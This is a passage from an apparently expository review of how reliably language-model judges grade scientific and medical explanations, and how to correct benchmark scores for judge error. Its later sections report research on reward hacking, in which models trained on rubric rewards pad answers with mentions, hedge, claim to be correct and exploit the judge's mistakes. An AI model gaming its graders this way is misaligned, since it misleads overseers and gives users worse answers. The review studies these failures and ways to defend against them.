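If physicians made mistakes independently, HealthBench's disagreement rate of 22.5% would imply that each is wrong about 13% of the time, and that a majority of three would be wrong less than 5% of the time. The real benefit of a majority vote is probably smaller because markers tend to split on the same borderline cases, where a third vote is little more reliable than the first two. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' agreement was 75.3% overall but 48% for borderline abnormal cells.

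### Is human agreement a ceiling?

BLUEX v2 treats agreement between people as the practical ceiling for a judge. That is a sensible target, but a judge can exceed it. If two physicians each had a 13% error rate, they would agree with each other 77.5% of the time, while a judge that was always right would agree with either of them 87% of the time. A judge that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other could therefore still make many mistakes.

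A judge can also exceed the ceiling by sharing a physician's mistakes. If both accept confident writing too readily, for instance, they will agree more often without being more accurate. Comparing the judge with a majority of several experts reduces the effect of one expert's errors, but not of errors the judge shares with most of them. A stronger test uses questions whose answers researchers can compute.

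### A test with computed answers

In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) ran such a test on research into perovskite solar cells, which use a family of crystalline materials to absorb light. They calculated the answers to 755 questions from 45,441 records of experimental cells. Some answers were a single value from one paper, and others were a count, a median, or a trend over several years.

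Six question-answering systems, all built on the open model Qwen3-14B, answered every question in two to five sentences. One had no access to the literature, four searched it in different ways, and one could also query the database of records. Together they gave 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were right.

Three judges then graded all the answers under three conditions. In the first, they received the correct answer and the permitted margin of error. In the second, they received the passages the system had retrieved and any database queries and results. In the third, they saw only the question and the answer being graded.

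| Judge | What it received | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Answer key | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Question and answer only | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer key | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
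| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Question and answer only | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer key | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 0.248 | 25.6% | 44.5% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Question and answer only | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

*The true accuracy was 20.4%.*

Opus 5.5 graded almost perfectly with the answer key and much worse without it. The retrieved material barely helped, which is understandable because many questions covered dozens or hundreds of papers and the judge received at most eight passages, too few to check a median, for example. It helped the two Qwen judges more, but their verdicts were still poor.

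The second row shows how an average can hide grading errors. Out of every 1,000 answers, 204 were right and 796 were wrong. With the retrieved material, Opus 5.5 rejected about 68 of the right answers and accepted about 71 of the wrong ones. These errors almost cancelled out, so the reported accuracy of 20.8% was close to the true 20.4%, even though the judge had failed a third of the right answers. Grading the answers again would not have revealed the problem, because Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict 97.7% of the time when Han and colleagues repeated the grading for 300 answers in this condition.

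Grading without the key also affected the rankings. Six systems make 15 pairs, and Opus 5.5 put all 15 in the right order with the key, 14 with the retrieved material and 13 with neither. Without the key or the material, Qwen3-14B got 7 of the 15 pairs wrong. It ranked the system with no access to the literature first, although only 4.2% of that system's answers were right. Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of the same system's wrong answers and also ranked it first.

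Even the strongest judge, Opus 5.5, was more lenient with some systems than with others. Without the key or the material, it accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the system that could query the database, but only 6% to 11% of those from the text-search systems. As a result, it put the database system's accuracy at 66.4%, when the true figure was 52.6%. Access to the queries helped it catch some errors, such as a mean calculated instead of a median, but it still accepted 26.0% of the database system's wrong answers.

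These were numerical claims, each with one right value within a small margin, whereas an explanation rarely has a single right answer. The kappa of 0.982 therefore shows how well a strong judge can compare an answer with a key, but it is weak evidence of how well the judge would grade reasons against a curator's note.

The results without an answer key may understate how well a judge would do in genetics, where it can read the whole paper that an explanation describes. But Opus 5.5 also struggled when the answer came from a single paper. It accepted 35.0% of the wrong answers to such questions when given no evidence and 30.0% when given the retrieved passages. Han and colleagues note that a paper may report several versions of a cell, so a wrong answer can be a real number from the right paper. A model that confuses two variants in a genetics paper makes the same kind of mistake.

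Some other tests of judges have been much easier. Nananukul and Kejriwal checked whether their judge could recognise when two exam questions matched. It accepted 119 of 120 paraphrases and rejected all 156 mismatched pairs, but the mismatched questions were paired at random. Two explanations of the same genetics paper are harder to tell apart because they share a gene, a disease and most of their vocabulary, even when one of them misreads the experiment.

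### Can judges spot a bad reason for a right answer?

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked each model to answer a question correctly but support the answer with a wrong explanation that gave no hint of being wrong. They then showed each model its own text and asked whether the text gave the right answer with incorrect or misleading reasoning.

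On average, the models answered yes 79% of the time. GPT-4o always answered yes, compared with 62% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and only 47% for GPT-5. When the instruction was to leave out a key step rather than make an error, the models labelled the reasoning incomplete only 46% of the time.

GPT-4o's perfect score may overstate its ability, because the expected reply was always yes and a model that agreed with every question would also have scored 100%. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they could not fully separate a tendency to agree from the ability they wanted to measure. GPT-5's low score is also ambiguous, because nobody independently checked that the explanations were wrong. GPT-5 may have failed to recognise bad reasoning, or it may have failed to write any. A better test would mix sound and flawed explanations, have experts confirm which were which, and ask the same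 question about all of them.

The physics study by Yeadon and colleagues came closer to that design, and even its strongest judge missed about a quarter of the flawed solutions.

Judge models also accepted incomplete reasoning in other studies. In one example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a model drew a conclusion from two facts but left out the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, but the judge models accepted it, probably because they supplied the missing rule themselves. Mao and colleagues examined 64 student solutions for which Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the human marker's by at least two points. In 20 of them, the main problem was that the judge was too lenient about gaps in the logic. In another 26, the judge and the marker disagreed about how serious an error was, and the judge often gave credit for work that followed from a mistake.

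A judge's reasoning can show how it makes this kind of error. *C2-Faith* (2026) altered steps in chains of reasoning and asked o4-mini to find the changes. When the model missed one, it tended to write that the step "directly follows" from what came before, without checking whether it did. It did better when the altered step contained concrete mathematics, such as a fraction or a square root.

In the invented genetics example, a model might write only that the enzyme kept 8% of its activity and that PS3 therefore applies. A judge that knows the rules for PS3 could mentally add the forty comparison variants from the paper and pass the explanation, although the model never mentioned them. Asking the judge to quote the sentence in the explanation that meets each criterion would make this mistake easier to detect.

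Judges should do better when they know what the flaw is. *Solver to System* (2026) graded models' reasons for calling a piece of simulation code invalid. The judge received a working version of the code and a person's note on what should go wrong. An expert who had not seen the judge's verdicts graded 20 of the same explanations. The two disagreed twice about whether an explanation contained an incorrect claim, and the judge was stricter both times. With only 20 cases, the true disagreement rate could be from about 1% to 32%.

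### Length, order, style and familiar text

Judges can also respond to features of a text that don't affect its quality. These biases are hard to measure because texts that differ in these features often differ in content too.

Length is the clearest example. Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, normal and detailed responses to 406 clinical cases. The median response grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from about 820 to 2,500 for Qwen3.8-Max, and both models' scores rose. The judge may have given higher scores for length itself, but longer responses can also cover more of the rubric's points. To separate these explanations, a researcher could pad a response with sentences that add nothing and see whether its score still rises.

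Order matters only when a judge compares two texts, not when it checks one response against a rubric. Researchers can measure the effect by swapping the texts and counting how many verdicts change, or cancel it out by using both orders, as in CGBench.

Judges also seem to grade text by other models more accurately than text by people. Mao and colleagues compared the 224 student solutions with 224 solutions to the same problems written by models imitating students. Human experts marked both sets.

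| Judge | Exact match on models' solutions | Exact match on students' solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% |

Changing the surface style of the solutions did not close the gap. The students' errors were more varied than the models', and the students' steps were harder for a language model to predict. Some of the gap may therefore come from the mistakes themselves rather than the wording. Either way, a benchmark builder who has tested a judge only on models' explanations can't assume that it will work equally well on curators' notes.

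Mancoridis and Hitzig cite studies showing that model judges favour their own writing, and others showing that different companies' models often make the same mistakes. Using a judge from another company avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but several judges can still agree and all be wrong because they share the same mistakes. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric's wording without using human grades as a guide made judges agree more with one another but no more with people.

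When Hisada and colleagues graded the same responses twice without changing anything, 7.3% of the verdicts changed. Adapting criteria to Japanese medicine, for example by replacing a foreign emergency number, changed 17.7% of the verdicts on those criteria. The ranking of the 18 models still stayed broadly the same, so a stable ranking does not prove that the individual verdicts are right.

### How judges compare with human graders

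*ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) was an early large test of how well judges grade explanations, with 3,500 explanations of answers to everyday reasoning questions. Five crowdworkers rated each one on eight criteria, such as whether the facts were true and whether the explanation contained unnecessary information. A model had rewritten some of the explanations to read more smoothly, so that fluent writing would not reveal which ones were better.

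GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.72 with the crowdworkers' majority rating. The correlation was highest, at 0.93, for whether an explanation contrasted the possible answers, but it was only 0.54 for whether an explanation contained unnecessary information.

Brassard and colleagues also tested whether a model could stand in for a missing crowdworker. The combined ratings of two crowdworkers and a model had a correlation of 0.83 with the original majority rating of five crowdworkers, compared with 0.89 for three crowdworkers. This comparison favours people, because the third crowdworker's rating was also part of the original majority. The models are also several generations old. Still, their recommendation to use models for early filtering and people for the final evaluation fits the later evidence on missing steps.

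Model judges tend to do better with specific yes-or-no criteria. In *Idea2Plan*, Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025) asked models to turn research ideas into plans, then graded the plans with questions such as whether a plan addressed possible misuse. They compared five model judges with human graders on ten plans based on five papers. The best judge, o4-mini, had an F1 of 0.91, while random guessing had 0.49. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.89 and cost about half a cent per plan, compared with 16 cents for o4-mini.

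Two other judges in the test had similar F1 scores but erred in opposite directions. GPT-5-mini found 93% of the criteria that people had marked as met, but 22% of its passes were wrong. GPT-5 found only 85%, but just 8% of its passes were wrong. The test used plans from only five papers, so the order of the judges could easily change. The questions also mostly test whether a plan mentions something, which is easier to judge than whether its reasoning is sound.

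Zhao and colleagues' automated grader agreed with the majority of the three physicians on 94.5% of the criteria, for a kappa of 0.86. The table breaks the results down by type of criterion.

| What the criterion tests | Physicians | Automated grader |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 0.962 | 0.968 |
| Avoiding critical errors | 0.930 | 0.906 |
| Finding information in the report | 0.873 | 0.912 |
| Stating the right rule and its source | 0.871 | 0.902 |
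| Recommendations | 0.809 | 0.873 |
| Applying evidence to the patient | 0.801 | 0.848 |

*Agreement measured by macro-F1. The physicians' figures are averages.*

Both the grader and the physicians did worst on applying evidence. The grader scored higher on most types of criterion, but the two columns use slightly different standards, because each physician was assessed against a verdict that excluded their own vote. Zhao and colleagues warn against reading the grader's higher scores on the two evidence criteria as an advantage over physicians, because those criteria were ambiguous. All the graded responses came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the grader may be less accurate on responses from other models.

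Results from other fields are mixed. In PRBench, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (a kappa of about 0.60, compared with 0.59). In BLUEX v2, the judge's kappa was 0.69 with one reviewer and 0.64 with the other, well below the 0.82 between the two reviewers. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.76 between a small open judge and human graders on 664 criteria. When both also named the step that a criterion referred to, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time, so a judge can give the right verdict while citing the wrong part of an explanation.

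Judges also differ in whether they err towards leniency or strictness. Most of the judge's mistakes in BLUEX v2 were too lenient, but the three judges in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) were stricter than experts on research plans. A builder therefore has to test a judge on the benchmark's own material. *Agreement Without Alignment* also summarises findings from essay scoring and instruction following that may help. Judges tended to agree more with people when given representative examples, more context and one criterion at a time, and less when the rubric was more complex.

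How people check a judge also affects the result. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, the expert checker, a veterinarian, saw each of the judge's verdicts and the reason for it before assessing it. Anyone who reads a plausible reason first may be inclined to accept it. A blind check, like the one in *Solver to System*, avoids that problem.

LifeSciBench has thousands of rubric criteria, so it needs its automated grader checked against experts more than most benchmarks do. Liu and colleagues describe a sensible check, in which independent experts scored a sample of responses with the same rubrics. They say they report the correlation between expert and automated scores, the average error, and how often the two agreed on a pass, but their paper contains none of these figures. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the small gap between the average scores of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro comes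 from the models or the grader.

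## How do grading errors change the reported result?

A model's score rises each time the judge passes a bad explanation and falls each time the judge fails a good one. Researchers who know how often each error happens can estimate the score a perfect judge would have given. For CGBench, this correction lowers the best explanation score from 70% to about 34%, although the check on the judge was too small to make either figure reliable.

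### From the true rate to the reported rate

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good explanations that the judge passes, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad ones that it fails. The judge's passes are a mixture of good explanations and bad ones it let through:

observed rate = TPR × true rate + (1 − TNR) × (1 − true rate)

In the earlier example of 100 explanations, this gives 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40, or 64%.

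The same judge can be too generous to a weak model and too harsh on a strong one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the two kinds of error cancel when the true rate equals

false acceptance rate / (false acceptance rate + false rejection rate)

The judge overstates true rates below the balance point, where its two kinds of error cancel out, and understates those above it. If it accepts 30% of bad explanations and rejects 10% of good ones, the balance point is 75%. A model with a true rate of 40% would then score 54%, and one with a true rate of 90% would score 84%, so the gap between them would shrink from 50 percentage points to 30. In the solar-cell study, the balance point for Opus 5.5 with the retrieved material was about 21%, close to the true accuracy, so the grading errors almost cancelled out.

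### Working backwards

Solving the equation for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. For the 100 explanations, it gives (0.64 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.75 − 1), or 0.60, which matches the expert's figure. The denominator, *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad explanations equally often. When it is 0, the score contains no information about the true rate.

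The correction is only as reliable as the error rates used in it. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the rapid test's TPR of 94.1% and TNR of 96.9%, both taken from an earlier study, lowers the estimate to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the TNR, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. CGBench's judge is much less accurate than this test, and its error rates also come from a small sample.

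### Correcting CGBench's scores

Queen and colleagues checked their judge on 40 explanations by GPT-4o and Llama 4, all for correct codes. With help from a medical trainee, they rated how well each explanation corresponded to the curator's on a scale from 1 to 5. They counted 4 and 5 as matches and 1 and 2 as mismatches, and dropped the neutral 3s. With the prompt they chose, the judge passed every match (TPR 1.00) but also passed 55% of the mismatches (TNR 0.45).

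With these rates, the correction simplifies to (observed rate − 0.55) / 0.45. Queen and colleagues did not correct their scores, so the last column below is a new calculation from their published figures.

| Model | Reported agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 30 examples | 0.704 | 0.34 |
| o4-mini, 30 examples | 0.683 | 0.30 |
| o4-mini, no examples | 0.657 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4, 30 examples | 0.564 | 0.03 |
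| Llama 4, no examples | 0.534 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.486 | −0.14 |

Two of the corrected rates are negative, which a true rate can't be. A judge that passes 55% of mismatches should score even a model whose explanations never match at about 0.55. Llama 4's score of 0.534 is close enough to 0.55 for chance to explain the difference. GPT-4o's score of 0.486 is about two standard errors below 0.55, so chance is a less likely explanation.

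Edwards and colleagues explain that impossible values arise when the assumed error rates are wrong or do not apply outside the sample used to estimate them. Both are plausible here, because the sample was small and the judge may have been stricter with the explanations GPT-4o wrote without examples than with the mixture of explanations in the review. A TNR of 0.52 instead of 0.45 would make the corrected value positive.

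The number of mismatches in the review is unclear and can't be worked out from the published F1 scores. Under the usual formula, those scores imply 0.5, 0.8 and 1.25 matches per mismatch for the three prompts, even though all three were tested on the same explanations. The TPR and TNR are therefore a safer basis for the calculation. If there were 20 mismatches, the 95% interval for the TNR would run from 0.26 to 0.66. Queen and colleagues report ±0.004 beside the TNR, which is far too small to include this uncertainty.

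The next table shows how a larger sample would narrow the range for the corrected value of GPT-4o's best score, assuming that the judge never rejects a match and that the 0.704 is exact.

| Mismatches reviewed | 95% interval for the TNR | Corrected value of 0.704 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.26–0.66 | Below 0 to 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.36–0.55 | 0.17–0.46 |
| 400 | 0.40–0.50 | 0.26–0.41 |

The real uncertainty is greater, because the TPR and the 0.704 are also estimates. Lee and colleagues give a formula for an interval that accounts for all three sources of error. With 20 matches, 20 mismatches and 110 scored explanations, the interval runs from 0 to about 0.71.

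The review may also make the judge look better than it is. Queen and colleagues dropped neutral ratings, which probably went to the borderline cases that are hardest to grade. They also used the same 40 explanations to choose the prompt and to measure its accuracy. The chosen prompt's TNR was 0.45, compared with 0.375 for the other two, a difference of one or two explanations if there were 20 mismatches. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge needs more extensive validation.

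### Which of CGBench's claims survive?

The finding that many explanations differ from the curators' holds up well. If the judge never rejects a match, at least about 30% of GPT-4o's explanations differed even in its best setting, since every rejection was a real mismatch and any wrongly accepted explanations would add to that figure. The judge may still reject some matches, because accepting 20 out of 20 is compatible with a TPR as low as 0.84. With that TPR and the highest plausible TNR, 0.66, true agreement would be 73%, so 27% of the explanations would still differ.

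The exact rates are much less reliable, so a reader can't conclude that GPT-4o's explanations matched the curators' 70% of the time, or 34% of the time.

If the judge errs at the same rates for every model, the reported gaps between models are too small. With 30 examples, GPT-4o led Llama 4 by 14 points, and dividing by a J of 0.45 raises the lead to 31 points. But if the error rates differ, they could account for the whole lead. Suppose the true agreement was 34% for both models, and the judge accepted 55% of GPT-4o's mismatches and 34% of Llama 4's. The reported scores would be 70% and 56%, almost exactly what Queen and colleagues found. GPT-4o's improvement with examples could also come from judging errors. If copying the curators' style had raised the share of its mismatches that the judge accepted from 22% to 55%, its score would have risen from 49% to 70% with its true agreement still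 at 34%.

The solar-cell study found differences of this size. The review did not report separate error rates for GPT-4o and Llama 4, which matters because the gap between those two models is CGBench's best evidence that explanation scores add information beyond the labels. The review included no explanations from o4-mini.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a correction can fail badly when it applies the same error rates to two models. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, where an answer key gives the true accuracy. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but grades from the judge, Mistral Large, placed it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3 points. The judge had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers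 but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using separate error rates for each model gave a gap close to zero, but the interval was more than 100 points wide.

### Combining expert and judge grades

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects a judge's score without estimating the two error rates separately. Experts grade a random sample of a model's explanations and the judge grades all of them. Researchers then measure how far the judge was off on the sample and subtract that from its score on the rest:

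estimate = judge's rate on the rest − (judge's rate on the sample − experts' rate on the sample)

Suppose a model writes 1,000 explanations and experts grade 100 of them, chosen at random. The experts pass 45. The judge passes 44 of those 45 and 28 of the other 55, for a total of 72, so its pass rate is 27 points too high. If it passes 70% of the remaining 900, the corrected estimate is 70 − 27, or 43%.

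This judge doesn't help much. The experts' grades alone would give 45% with a standard error of 5.0 points, and the combined estimate has a standard error of 4.9. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when it is less accurate:

estimate = experts' rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the sample)

A weight λ of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. In this example the best weight is about 0.52, which gives an estimate of 44% with a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. Without the judge, experts would have to grade about 32 more explanations to reach the same precision. If the judge accepted only 10% of bad explanations and rejected 5% of good ones, they would have to grade about 180 more to match its precision.

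Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' responses. They used two judges and three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. They treated a random 10% of the votes as the human-graded sample and repeated the test 1,000 times.

| Method | Average width of the 90% interval |
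|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 35–44 points |
| PPI++ | 27–30 points |

Without correction, the judge's 90% interval never contained the true value in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair. Even the best corrected intervals were wide, because each sample had fewer than 50 human votes.

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it can still work when the expert-graded sample has a different share of good explanations from the benchmark. For example, a judge that accepts 90% of good explanations (TPR 0.9) and rejects 70% of bad ones (TNR 0.7) would mark 60% as good in an expert-graded sample where only half are, which is 10 points too high. If 80% of the benchmark's explanations are good, it would mark 78% as good. Prediction-powered inference would subtract the 10 points and give 68%, while Rogan–Gladen would give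 the correct 80%.

A benchmark builder can avoid this problem by drawing the sample at random from the explanations being scored. Prediction-powered inference is then the better choice, as long as experts grade a separate sample for each model. But it doesn't fully correct for a poor judge. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

### How many explanations should experts grade?

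Expert grades alone are sometimes better than a judge's corrected grades, depending on the judge. Lee and colleagues compared the Rogan–Gladen correction with averaging the same number of expert grades. If a judge is equally good at recognising good and bad explanations, it must be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, for the correction to be more precise. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. By the same calculation, correcting the grades from CGBench's judge would take more than three times as many expert grades as averaging expert grades alone to reach the same precision.

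PPI++ doesn't need as accurate a judge, because it can give a weak judge's grades little weight. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests using the squared correlation between the judge's and experts' grades to decide whether a judge is worth using. A judge at 0.4 or above is worth using because it makes each expert grade count for about 1.5, while a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. CGBench's judge would score about 0.22 if the true agreement were 34%. Arawjo's software doesn't report results based on fewer than 15 human grades, because these methods can do worse than the human grades alone when the sample is very small.

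Expert grading is more useful where the judge is least reliable. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having the judge grade everything and people grade a subsample, with more human grades for the types of item on which the judge predicts human grades poorly. In genetics, experts might grade more explanations for codes with complicated rules. The analysis then has to weight the grades, because the subsample has a different mix of codes from the benchmark. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten good and ten bad explanations, then grading more of whichever type adds more uncertainty. This is hard to plan because nobody knows whether an explanation is good or bad until an expert has graded it.

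Experts could have graded all the explanations in CGBench's published comparison themselves, without the judge. The comparison covers three models with two prompts each, and each combination produced roughly 100 correct codes, so there are about 600 explanations to grade. At five minutes each, one person could grade them in 50 hours. A judge is more useful when there are thousands of explanations, as in the gene task, or when new models arrive every month, though each new model still needs its own expert-graded sample.

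### Reporting intervals and rankings

Analysing the judge's raw scores can lead to false conclusions even when the agreement statistic is high. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, the risk of finding a difference between two equally good systems was highest when agreement between judge and human was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one system looks statistically significant.

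The published interval should include the uncertainty in both the model's score and the judge's error rates. Rogan and Gladen's original formula for this interval performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Lee and colleagues use a later version that works better with small samples. In their simulations, its intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, as intended, while intervals based on the raw scores almost never did.

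Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's TPR, TNR and J for each model, along with the number of expert grades and whether the models share them. If J differs clearly between two models, researchers should not correct both with the same error rates. Using the same rates can also give a wrong result when the J values are similar. On MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, Gemma and Qwen were almost tied, and the difference in J could have been due to chance. With Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen, and the 95% interval excluded a tie.

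Researchers also need to check the ranking itself. One method is to draw new random samples, with replacement, from both the expert-graded and the judge-graded explanations, recalculate every model's corrected score, and repeat this a thousand times to see how often each model comes first. Researchers should compare models on the same items, which for CGBench would mean using only those where both models chose the right code. Arawjo's software puts models in the same band when the evidence can't show which is better. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to rankings in which researchers use earlier human votes to decide which models people should compare next. This lets them use more of the human grading on models that are nearly tied.

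## What happens when explanation scores become a target?

Correcting a score for the judge's errors works only if the judge keeps making them at the same rate. That rate may change once developers train a model to earn high explanation scores, because the model can learn to write the kinds of bad explanations the judge accepts. Developers already train models on rubric scores, so a flaw in the scoring can affect the text that people read.

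### Turning a rubric into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to produce the kind that earns a high reward. For mathematics, the reward can be a point for the right final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that this reward doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. It also doesn't work for questions without a single right answer.

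Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubric scores instead, with about 20,000 questions in medicine and another 20,000 in science. The method has four steps:

1. A strong model reads a question and its reference answer and writes a rubric. It marks each criterion as essential, important, optional or a "pitfall" to avoid.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
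3. A judge scores each answer, either one criterion at a time or with a single mark based on the whole rubric.
4. The training program compares the 16 scores and adjusts the model to favour the better answers.

The size of the adjustment depends on how far an answer is above or below the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model writes four explanations of the invented enzyme paper, which score 5, 4, 3 and 0 out of 5 on the rubric. Their advantages are +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60. If the second is answer C, which gave mostly good reasons for the wrong code, training will make that answer more likely, because the rubric has no criterion for the code.

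The method works well by some measures. Gunjal and colleagues' best version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench than a model trained on a judge's overall marks without a rubric. It also scored up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, so the benefit was not limited to rubric scores.

Experts have confirmed gains in two other projects. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* trained a model to write research plans, and machine-learning experts preferred its plans to the untrained model's in 70% of comparisons. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), clinicians compared how a model handled 97 simulated cases before and after training. They didn't know which version was which, and they preferred the trained one in 87.6% of cases.

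However, the experts found the trained model's research plan more feasible in only 36.4% of comparisons and clearer in only 43.7%.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a much larger conflict. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench. They measured coverage, the usual score on each question's criteria, and appropriateness, the score on a separate set of physician-written criteria about whether the response makes the right decision for the patient.

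| Version of Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

With the ordinary rubric reward, coverage rose by about five points while appropriateness fell by more than half. The trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters in reply to a message that said only "My baby has a fever". It failed both physician criteria, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

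*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found the same conflict even with a fairly accurate judge. Three leading models compared medical answers from before and after training. They preferred the answers from after training on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred those from before training on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

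Models rather than clinicians judged the answers in both studies, so they provide weaker evidence of decline than the two expert comparisons provide of improvement. The effect also varies by subject. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges that did not see the rubrics both preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained model in creative writing, but they disagreed about science.

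### How models game a rubric

The simplest way to raise an explanation score is to mention everything a rubric might contain. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the available points were for including something, while only 8.6% were for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly.

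This incentive exists before any training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about the same size as the change from a harmless paraphrase.

Scoring each criterion separately may also encourage longer answers. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares this method with giving a single mark for the whole rubric. After 200 training steps, separate scoring led to a higher HealthBench Hard score (56.2 against 50.5, before adjusting for length). The report suggests that a single mark stops rising once the judge considers the answer good enough, while separate scoring keeps rewarding each additional criterion the answer meets.

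Models can also exploit a judge's mistakes. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that a model had newly met according to its training judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge in medicine, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these at first and 65% later. Typically, the judge had credited an answer for meeting one part of a two-part criterion, for something it did not state, or for only mentioning the general topic. An error rate measured at the start of training could therefore be badly out of date by the end.

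Models can also gain points through the way they present their answers. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary to satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized". *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes models that earned points by claiming that their answers were correct. GPT-4o's explanation score on CGBench may have risen partly because the model copied the curators' style.

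However, style alone doesn't always raise scores. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* reports that a small model trained to imitate reference plans copied their style, down to the first word, but met only 3.4% of the rubric criteria, compared with 12.0% before training.

There is less direct evidence for hedging, but a rubric that awards points and never deducts them clearly encourages it. A model could write that the enzyme test "supports damage, although the splicing result may be the main cause". A lenient judge might pass this explanation whether the curator relied on the enzyme test or on splicing, even though it doesn't commit to either reading.

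### Which defences work?

Penalties for wrong statements should discourage guessing. If a claim earns *g* points when it is right and loses *c* points when it is wrong, adding it pays only if the chance that it is right exceeds

c / (g + c)

If a right claim earns one point and a wrong one loses two, the model should make a claim only when its confidence is at least 67%.

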